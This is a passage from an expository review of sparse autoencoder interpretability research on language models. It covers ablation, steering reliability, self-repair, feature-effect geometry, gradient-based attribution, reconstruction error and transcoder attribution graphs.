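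Features matched by word may not represent the same thing. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the feature for "al" lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. But the Gemma Scope feature is labeled "the word et" and the BatchTopK feature is labeled "et al. citation abbreviation", so the two may fire in different places.

Across 627 features matched by token, deleting a feature moved the token's rank by an average of 278 places with BatchTopK and 196 with Gemma Scope. In a more controlled comparison on one layer, JumpReLU features moved the rank further than TopK features. Since Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, Cho and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that the activation function alone does not explain the difference, and they suspect other parts of the training recipe. The evidence for a reversal is weak because TopK and BatchTopK are different designs,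 and because the TopK SAE with 25 active features had the larger effect when measured on the logit instead of the rank.

### Writing French and understanding it

Even a large effect does not show which ability the model has lost. Deng and colleagues looked for features that were much more active in one language than in nine others. They removed the directions of the top two features for each language from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models became much worse at predicting text in that language and changed little on the others. Deng and colleagues describe this as a loss of language-specific capabilities, but a model that understood French perfectly and never wrote it would also be bad at predicting the next French word.

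*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study from the 2026 ICML conference, tested a model's ability to produce French separately from its ability to understand it. Ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left intact its comprehension of French and its performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The study concludes that such edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

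An edit that stops a model from writing French may leave its knowledge of French intact, so that it can still answer a question in English about a French text. If the edit had removed that knowledge, the model should fail at every task that requires it. Ablating a feature cannot remove knowledge permanently, because the weights stay the same and the model produces French again once the ablation stops. Even during ablation, earlier layers have already processed the French words, and other features may carry their meaning forward.

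The result shows that this feature is not necessary for comprehension. The study also concludes that production and comprehension use separate mechanisms, but the result is weaker evidence for that. Writing French may be easier to disrupt than understanding it, so a modest disturbance would affect writing first. The case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger if deleting another feature harmed comprehension but not production.

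Deleting features has also fallen short in attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that setting features to zero was ineffective and that they had to be set to negative values. SAE features are never negative in ordinary use, so a negative value goes beyond deleting the feature and pushes the activation in the opposite direction. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that tests of a model's output cannot distinguish deleted features from suppressed ones, and instead tests whether the missing features can be restored inside the model.

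### Redundancy and self-repair

A feature can carry information that the model uses and still have no effect when deleted alone. If either of two features is enough to keep the model writing French, it will stop only when both are deleted. Deng and colleagues found a partial version of this in some layers of Gemma 2 2B, where deleting the top two French features together harmed the prediction of French text more than the sum of their separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Redundancy would explain the French result, but larger edits may also do disproportionate harm for other reasons.

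Later layers can also compensate for a deletion, an effect researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, in Pythia 160M. For many tokens, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward.

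Ahmad and colleagues argue that, in general, self-repair occurs because a later unit was already counteracting the signal and stops when the signal is deleted. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5, for a net contribution of 2.5. If a researcher deletes the first neuron, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 2.5 instead of 4. The smaller drop makes it look as if the second neuron repaired part of the damage, but it only stopped subtracting.

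They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. In each one, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed those neurons' values in steps and measured the contribution E of 81 later units, which were neurons or directions in the weights. Their proposed law is

E = own + γλ

where "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is fixed. A unit that switched on only after a deletion would not follow a straight line like this. For 68 of the 81 units, γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative, meaning that the unit opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a backup that waits for damage, at least for these units.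 Ahmad and colleagues chose them for their connection to words about truth and studied one main task, so the share that oppose the signal may be different elsewhere.

Layers often oppose each other in unedited models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The next layer opposed a contribution more strongly when they doubled it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added to the activation in the missing direction, especially early in the network.

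Patrawala and colleagues' analysis of how a layer responds to small changes suggests how correction by the next layer could hide a feature's role. Where correction occurred, the next layer cancelled some of the previous layer's main directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. If a feature lies along a direction that the next layer cancels completely, that layer subtracts fᵢdᵢ in the ordinary run. After ablation it has nothing to subtract, so the activation leaving the layer is the same in both runs. The feature may still have affected something else in that layer, or the model may have been discarding it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly.

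### Interpreting a drop or its absence

If deleting a feature lowers the score more than a good control does, the output depended on that feature's contribution in the texts tested, though the effect may differ elsewhere. The drop does not confirm the feature's label. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 22 features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that four separate searches had all labeled as translation features. Deleting one of them, in layer 12, lowered a 100-point translation score by 8 to 15 points, by far the largest effect among the features listed with it. But amplifying it also lowered the score, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translation when amplified and harmed it when deleted.

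Deleting several features together can reveal dependence that deleting them one at a time misses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removing a few features eliminated the models' performance on verb agreement even with every reconstruction error left in place, so the errors alone could not support the task. Joint deletion does not show how much each feature contributed, and deleting a larger set requires a larger control set.

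If deleting several features together also has no effect, the chosen features may have missed the relevant information. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied how Gemma 3 4B chooses the language of a translation. They edited the activation of the last token in the prompt at one layer at a time. When they replaced it with an activation from a successful translation into English, or added the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, 76 to 97% of the outputs switched to English. When they removed features for the original language, added features for English, or did both, the share stayed at its usual 0 to 5%. Using up to 100 features or quadrupling the strength of the edit did not help.

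This activation strongly influenced the output language, but the chosen features captured that influence poorly. A researcher who had tried only the feature edits might have concluded that the activation had no influence. In the two layers where the switch to English appeared, the 50 best features accounted for only about half of the direction that caused it. Some of the rest may lie in the reconstruction error, which feature edits don't change. Qian and Scherrer caution that another dictionary might represent the switch sparsely.

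For closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, the features captured the difference much better. Fifty of them accounted for 91 to 95% of the direction, but editing them still did not change the output language. Even replacing the entire activation switched only 6 to 7% of outputs. Activations at other token positions or across several layers may determine the output language, so the failed feature edits are not evidence that the model doesn't use those features.

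## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Deleting a feature or turning it up changes the activation by a multiple of the same vector, the feature's decoder direction. That vector only determines the change at the layer where the edit takes place. Every later layer processes the change together with the rest of the activation, which differs from prompt to prompt, so the same edit can affect the output differently. Steering relies on the output changing in a similar way each time. If turning up a feature makes a model write about coffee on ten prompts, a researcher will expect the same on the eleventh.

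### How later layers change the effect

Normalisation alone can reverse a feature's effect on a token's logit. Before computing the logits, a model divides the last activation by a number proportional to its length. Suppose a feature contributes (3, 0) to a two-dimensional activation in two prompts, while everything else contributes (0, 4) in the first prompt and (0, −4) in the second. Dividing by the length gives the values below, which we treat as the logits of two tokens.

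| | With the feature | Without the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, +0.2) |
| Second prompt | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −0.2) |

The deletion lowers the first token's logit by the same amount in both prompts, but it raises the second token's logit in one and lowers it in the other. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports this kind of rescaling in experiments that ablated attention heads. Ablating a head shrank the normalisation factor, which amplified the remaining logits. If the head had been strongly predicting the correct token, other parts of the model were probably predicting it too, so the amplification partly made up for the head's missing contribution.

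MLP layers also make a feature's effect depend on context. Suppose deleting a feature lowers the input to a ReLU neuron by 3. If the input was 5, the neuron's output falls by 3. If it was 1, the output falls by only 1, and if it was negative, the output doesn't change. Attention can also carry the feature's contribution to other tokens, to an extent that depends on what those tokens are. Self-repair can alter the effect too, although *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating an attention layer affected only a few later layers.

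Steering vectors that don't come from an SAE have the same problem. Researchers usually build them from the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested vectors from seven types of prompt on 500 examples per dataset. All seven types shifted the output in the intended direction on average, but 29 to 43% of examples moved the opposite way. On individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. They conclude that steering is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour.

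Inconsistent effects also make claims about features hard to test. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers can use a feature to debug a model only if they can predict what an intervention will do and state what would count as failure. Many proposed features do not meet these conditions because the same intervention does not reliably produce the same shift on similar inputs.

### The cloud of effects

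Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how often SAE features have a consistent effect. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), deletes one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records how every logit changes. The changes in each context form a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, and these vectors together form the feature's effect cloud. The runs with and without the feature both leave out the SAE's reconstruction error, so FEGA measures the feature's effect in a model degraded by the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

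FEGA first scales each vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. If v₁, …, vₙ are the scaled vectors from n contexts, the main score is their average cosine similarity over all pairs:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ vᵢ · vₖ, summed over all i ≠ k

A feature with exactly the same effect in every context scores 1, and one with unrelated effects scores about 0. FEGA counts an effect as a single direction if it scores at least 0.80. For example, suppose each vector is the sum of a part shared by every context and a part unique to its own, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. The score is then the shared part's share of the squared length, so a feature passes if that share is at least 80%. The two changes in the normalisation example have a similarity of exactly 0.8, so an effect that FEGA counts as a single direction can still push some tokens in opposite directions in different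 contexts.

If a feature does not pass, FEGA checks for other patterns. The effects might lie at opposite ends of one line, form a few groups with different directions, or stay within a space of two to eight dimensions. They might also vary in a few dimensions around an average direction. Effects that spread over many dimensions count as diffuse, and some features fit none of these descriptions. FEGA assigns a pattern only if the feature has a measurable effect in at least eight contexts.

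### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on the feature's role. They distinguished value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as the fact that Paris is in France, from pointer-like features, which support operations whose results depend on the prompt, such as copying a word. The names come from programming, where a pointer stores the location of a value rather than the value itself. If a feature helps a model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, it has to affect different logits each time.

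They looked for both kinds in three SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had 65,536 features each and used the ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka designs. To find pointer-like features, they used four tasks:

- In the copying task, a sequence of arbitrary words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- In the word-labelling task, the prompt assigns a label to each of several pairs of words. The model has to find one of the pairs among distractors and give its label.
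- The rule task uses invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin", and asks the model to apply the rule to a new name.
- In the translation task, the model sees a few translated words and translates another. Hoang and colleagues call this task a hybrid because the answer also depends on vocabulary the model already knows.

They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. This gave 239 features across the tasks and SAEs. Some appear more than once, since four of the five TopK features for copying were also among the nine for word labelling.

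The value-like features came from prompts about which country a city is in. An automated search selected features for the same kind of Tokyo-to-Paris edit that Korznikov and colleagues used in their causal-editing test. The table includes only the value-like features with enough contexts to analyse.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
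|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Low-dimensional | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite directions or several groups | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No supported pattern | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Hoang and colleagues describe the pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse. This is true of 74 of the 80 features for which FEGA found a pattern, but the claim doesn't cover the other two-thirds of the 239 features, for which FEGA found no pattern. Those features also failed the single-direction test, so single directions are rare in the full set.

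Single directions were just as rare among value-like features, at 0.1 to 1.2% depending on the SAE. Low-dimensional effects were more common among value-like features (14 to 36%) than among pointer-like ones (about 1%). The selection method may explain part of this difference, because a pointer-like feature had to be active whatever the correct answer was, so it could hardly favour the same answer every time. A value-like feature, such as one for France, may be active mostly on French cities, for which the answer is always the same.

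Having few contexts may also have inflated the number of features counted as low-dimensional. Eight vectors cannot span more than eight dimensions, so eight unrelated effects would meet FEGA's published thresholds for an eight-dimensional pattern. Pointer-like features are active in nearly every prompt, but 1,661 of the 2,828 selected TopK features for the city task had too few usable contexts to analyse. Others probably had barely enough. Hoang and colleagues treat results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory.

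A feature that fails the single-direction test may still be useful for steering, because FEGA gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. Deleting a feature for France could lower the logit of "France" by the same amount in every prompt, but raise the logits of other countries in one prompt and of language names in another. If someone only wants to change how often the model writes "France", the consistent drop in its logit may be enough, although the side effects would be hard to predict.

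*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found strong effects on the one token that each feature's direction most favours. It used the model's weights to select the features. Deleting a selected feature changed that token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and SAE, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for another feature that was active in the same place and had a decoder direction of similar length. The selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. These results are compatible with FEGA's, because the test counted changes in either direction and compared two features on one prompt, rather than one feature across many prompts.

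### Important features without a fixed direction

To test whether the model used the pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues deleted each task's features together at the last token of the prompt. This time they added the reconstruction error back. They tested only examples that the unedited model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the nine TopK features for word labelling reduced accuracy to 18.4%. In 20 control runs, they deleted nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly, and accuracy averaged 93.6%.

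None of those nine features had a single-direction effect. A feature can therefore be very important to a task without giving a researcher a direction to steer with.

Deleting the selected features did more harm than the average control in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but how much more depended heavily on the SAE. On the copying task, accuracy was 65.1% without the five TopK features, compared with 95.7% for their controls. Without the five ReLU features, it was 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for their controls.

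These results show that the model depends on the features, but not that the features perform the lookup or the copying. Features that are active on nearly every example might instead represent the format of the task, such as that an answer should come next. Deleting them could then lower accuracy even if the model had found the right answer. The experiments also covered only one layer of one model.

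### What activation data cannot determine

Researchers often choose features for steering by measuring how their activity varies with a behaviour, for example with correlations or linear probes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such measurements do not generally determine what an intervention will do.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose x₂ is zero in every activation a researcher has observed, and consider two possible rules for the model's output:

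F = x₁ and F = x₁ + 10x₂

The two rules give the same output on all the data, so every correlation, probe or other score based on those data will be the same for both. Now the researcher adds the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to an activation. The output rises by 0.6 under the first rule and by 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.6 under the second. A third rule, F = x₁ − 10x₂, also fits the data, but under it the output falls by 7.4, so the data don't determine even the sign of the effect.

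The general proof works the same way. Let x₀ be one of the observed activations, and let z be a vector perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Adding z · (x − x₀) to the rule F leaves its value unchanged at every observed activation, but it adds u · z to the effect of adding a vector u. If u lies outside the span of the observed differences, we can choose z to give that effect any value.

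In Guo and colleagues' evaluation data, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the space spanned by the differences between activations. But they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in a group. The differences among 11 activations span at most 10 dimensions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands, so almost any vector would lie mostly outside their span. With enough varied text, the activations might span every dimension, and this argument would no longer rule out learning the steering vector's effect from data.

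The slope of a linear probe can misrepresent a feature's effect on the output. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the output equals x₂. A probe fitted to x₁ will have a slope of 1, but changing x₁ alone has no effect. The slope can also be misleading if the output is a curved function of the activation, because a line fitted across prompts may not match the output's sensitivity to the activation on any given prompt.

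Ablation complicates this further because the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature is 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the output depends on it only when it is active, with a slope of 1. Deleting the feature lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying its average value of 1 by the average slope of 0.1 gives only 0.1. In the experiments, the part of the effect that this calculation misses was larger than the part it captures for 17 to 52% of feature-task pairs, depending on the model.

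### Predicting the effect with gradients

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty because they have the model's weights. The gradient ∇F measures how the output would respond to a small change in each entry of the activation on a particular prompt. Deleting feature i at one token should therefore change the output by about

−fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇F)

The feature's value and the gradient are both specific to the prompt, so the estimate takes the context into account. A single backward pass gives the gradient needed to estimate the effects of all the features for that prompt.

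Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with prompts about which language people speak in a country. They ranked Gemma 2 9B's features by importance, measured from activations, then deleted the first-ranked and 23rd-ranked features one at a time. The table shows the probability of the correct answer.

| Correct answer | No deletion | First-ranked feature deleted | 23rd-ranked feature deleted |
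|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Arabic | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.462 |
| Italian | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

On the Turkish prompt, deleting the first-ranked feature removed a vector four times as long but had much less effect on the answer. The gradient predicted both changes well. The 23rd-ranked feature made the correct answer less likely in all three prompts, but by very different amounts. Deleting a set of ten features chosen with gradients had even less consistent effects. It raised the probability of "Turkish" to 0.457 and of "Arabic" to 0.511, but lowered that of "Italian". Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient method to do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

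The broader test covered 11 tasks and four models: GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. For deletions that changed the output, gradients predicted the direction of the change 91 to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Probes did so 17 to 35% of the time. Their rate was below 50% mostly because they read only the last token of the prompt. They predicted no change for features that were inactive there, and the test counted these predictions as wrong.

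Probes that averaged over the whole prompt removed most of this blind spot. But for 16 to 54% of features, they still gave a different direction of effect than the gradient estimates did, so the position of the probe was only part of the problem.

Gradients predict a feature's effect less well as edits get larger. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the largest estimated effect also had the largest measured effect when they steered with it. It did in all 28 when the step was one standard deviation, in 16 when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed value, and in 5 when the step was five times that value. Choosing a feature at random would succeed in about three. A large enough step can also move an activation off the curved surface where real activations lie.

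To test gradients for choosing features, the group selected sets of up to ten features on some prompts and deleted them on others. The gradient-selected sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights in all 28 cases. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the method in the Turkish example in 23 cases, but the results varied too much between tasks to establish a reliable advantage. The comparison counted changes in either direction, so someone who wants a particular change still has to check the direction and test for side effects.

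*Decodability is Not Causality* supports checking features against the model's sensitivity. In its experiment, Gemma 2 9B was told to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. Features were ranked by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by the size of the gradient, and the two lists of 100 had only 12 features in common. Deleting features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted, while deleting features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%. When the features were chosen on half the statements and tested on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12% of answers changed compared with 8.5%.

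Deleting the features had a fairly consistent effect on this task. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". Influential features could also be found without the gradient. Deleting features selected using only the probe and the features' activity changed 17.6% of the answers, so some of the probe's weakness may come from favouring features that are rarely active.

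Another way to deal with effects that vary by context is to explain each prompt separately. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component and traces the steps of the computation on one prompt at a time. Such an explanation doesn't assume that a feature plays the same role on other prompts, nor does it guarantee this.

### Changing the strength

The strength of an edit can change the kind of effect as well as its size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that activated most strongly on text containing disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction at strength 1,000 reduced this to zero. At 500, the model answered in a contemplative, philosophical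 voice instead of giving the disclaimer, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Both edits were large, since the activations had an average length of about 1,577.

Subtracting the direction of a disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B also changed the model's voice, making it speak as a collective "we", but here the text stayed coherent. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other change of voice that left the text coherent, because steering damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the voice. Standard checks for repetition and length missed much of this damage. In some cases, no outputs failed these checks even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its usual level.

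A feature's effect can also depend on which other features a researcher edits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three of Qwen's features, including the disclaimer feature, while the model wrote recipes and practical instructions. Subtracting any one of them at strength 500 left the text intact, but subtracting all three produced sentences with placeholders where the content should have been in 7 of 72 samples. The combined edit was nearly twice as large as each single one, so the researchers tested random directions of similar overall strength. These produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 samples, so size alone is unlikely to explain the result.

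### Reproducing Anthropic's steering results

Anthropic's best-known steering examples come from its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. In one, turning up a feature for transit infrastructure changed the model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce this kind of result with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

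The basic method worked. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink, and turning it down removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. Steering with a regret feature made the model write a sad continuation of a cheerful prompt about summer. Features for lists and for phrases such as "would have" also behaved as labelled. Useful steering strengths ranged from 2 for coffee to 15 for the phrases. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. Edits in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and those in late layers often had little effect.

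Some of the failures occurred because the label was inaccurate, not because the feature's effect was inconsistent. One feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down in a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labeled as relating to exposure to hazards, responded to the word "exposure" in any context, and turning it down also removed the word from a passage about photography. Both features had predictable effects once the researchers knew what activated them.

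Other failures appeared only at certain strengths. Turning up a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6 and 8. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at strengths 2, 5 and 10, and never a pigeon.

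Ronge and colleagues used one random seed and a setting that chooses words partly at random. A small edit could therefore have changed baseball to soccer by altering a close random choice, even if the tennis feature has no special connection to soccer. The robin is harder to explain this way because it appeared at three strengths, but all three runs used the same seed. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would show whether the feature reliably favours these answers.

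## What the dictionary leaves out

Steering and ablation change only the part of an activation that the dictionary has captured. The rest, the reconstruction error x − x̂, has no label. If the model depends on information in that error, a list of active features is an incomplete explanation, even if every label is right.

### The splice test

To find out how much the error matters, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, describes this splice test as the primary way to evaluate SAEs.

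Many papers convert the result to a percentage called loss recovered, where 0% is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero and 100% is the loss of the unedited model. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 12.0 when the layer is zeroed, and is 3.5 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is then (12 − 3.5)/(12 − 3), or 94%. Even a poor reconstruction can score well because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much. In this example, the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.5, which means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 39% on (geometric) average.

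Explained variance can be even more misleading. Suppose an activation has two independent entries. The first is 10 or −10 and has no effect on the next word. The second is 1 or −1 and determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". An SAE that reproduces the first entry perfectly and always returns 0 for the second explains 99% of the variance (100/101). If the logits of the two verbs differ by five times the second entry, the model gives the right verb a probability of 99.3% with the original activation. With the reconstruction, the model gives each verb 50%, and the loss on that word rises from 0.007 to 0.69.

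A small reconstruction error changes the loss by about g · (x̂ − x), where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The change in loss therefore depends on error along the directions to which later layers are sensitive, which may differ from the high-variance directions that explained variance weights most heavily.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on the Pythia models, reports a real case involving TopK SAEs with eight active features, trained on a middle layer.

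| Model | Training tokens for the SAE | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 10 million | 0.807 | 66.0% |
| Pythia 410M | 10 million | 0.961 | 76.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 50 million | 0.863 | 33.0% |

The larger model's activations varied about 18 times as much, so explained variance stayed high even though the error was nearly four times as large. The logged estimate of how many dimensions the variation effectively fills was 1.18 for this layer of the larger model, which implies that a single direction held at least 85% of the variance. An SAE could score well on this layer by reproducing little beyond that direction.

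These SAEs were undertrained, and the confidence intervals for the two models' losses overlap, so the log is weak evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct. With 32 active features and 100 million training tokens, the loss rose by only 8% in the larger model and 10% in the smaller one. The two rows for Pythia 70M are more informative, since longer training halved the damage while explained variance rose by less than six percentage points.

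### Dark matter

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for the damage. The SAEs might be poorly trained or use too few active features. Part of the signal might be dense, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong.

Also in 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did, and called the errors pathological. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the effect disappeared in follow-up studies that compared the reconstructions with changes in the direction of the difference between two random activations. A purely random direction may be too easy a comparison, because most of it lies along directions the model hardly uses. The errors do raise the loss,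 but there is little reason to think they are unusually harmful compared with changes that resemble natural variation.

Engels and colleagues then studied what the errors contain. If a dictionary lacks the direction for some concept, such as the rare features that SAEs missed on synthetic data, the concept's contribution ends up in the error, and a linear function of the activation may be able to predict that part of the error. They fitted such functions for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and these explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Shrinkage could not account for these results, because it would make the predicted error point along the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

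The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the rest, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was held fixed. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the lin
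early predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable.

If the trend continues, widening the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear error, but the trend does not prove that models contain information no sparse dictionary could describe. Nonlinear error fell when more features could be active. An SAE that can activate only a limited number of features may drop a weak concept when enough stronger ones are present. The resulting error depends on the whole combination of concepts, and widening the dictionary does not raise the limit. A better search for the active features, using the same dictionaries, reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not the only cause of the nonlinear error.

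Later work has reduced the damage by changing what SAEs are trained to preserve. End-to-end training runs the model on the reconstruction and penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Karvonen added this penalty to the usual squared error for only the last 25 million tokens of training, which cut the rise in loss on the splice test by 20 to 50%. A very small correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of this reduction, which suggests that much of the damage has a simple common cause.

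At least half of the gap still remained, and the effects on other tests were mixed. ReLU SAEs improved at probing and causal editing but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. A better splice score also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate description of the activation. Karvonen notes that training on predictions alone tends to worsen the reconstruction, because the model can reach similar predictions through different activations.

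### Error nodes in feature circuits

The error becomes part of the explanation when researchers connect features into a circuit, a graph of how they affect one another and the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* treats both features and errors as nodes. For verb agreement, one compares a prompt such as "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measures the model's preference m for "have" over "has". If the error is ε on the first prompt and ε′ on the second, its estimated effect is

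∇m · (ε′ − ε)

where the gradient is taken at ε. The same formula scores the features, and a threshold then removes the nodes with small effects. An error node can therefore have a precise score without anyone knowing what it represents.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, examined SAE error nodes in sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". It used a faithfulness score that is 1 when a circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 when it performs no better than a model with every node set to its average. Replacing most of the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

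Much of the information in the errors thus seems to reach features that the dictionaries capture a few layers later. The errors might hold intermediate steps in computing those features. They might also hold other concepts that the SAEs missed. Restoring a later feature repairs the result in either case, so the repair doesn't show which of these the errors contain.

The study also shows how an average can make a circuit look better than it is. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. On some prompts the model had almost no preference between the verbs, so calculating the score meant dividing by a number near zero, which produced extreme values. Without those prompts, the average was 0.53, with the circuit working well on about half of the remaining prompts and failing almost completely on the other half.

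### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs describe activations at one point in the network, so tracing an effect from one feature to the next still means going through the MLP between them. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, and its features stand in for the MLP's computation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that, for a given input, the links between transcoder features are linear if the attention patterns are held fixed.

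*Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic's researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features. On test prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, the most likely next token stayed the same 50% of the time. Larger transcoders did better, but a substantial error remained. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and, even with 30 million features, 21.7% for the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

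To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the part of each MLP output that the features miss, as an error node, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The result matches the real model exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the errors differ between inputs. The match would be just as exact if the error nodes supplied all of every MLP output, so it is not evidence that the features explain the model's output.

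An attribution graph shows how the tokens, features and errors in this local model contribute to the output. A feature's contribution to a later node is its value times the weight of the link between them. An error node contributes in the same way, but it has no incoming links, so any path traced back to it stops there.

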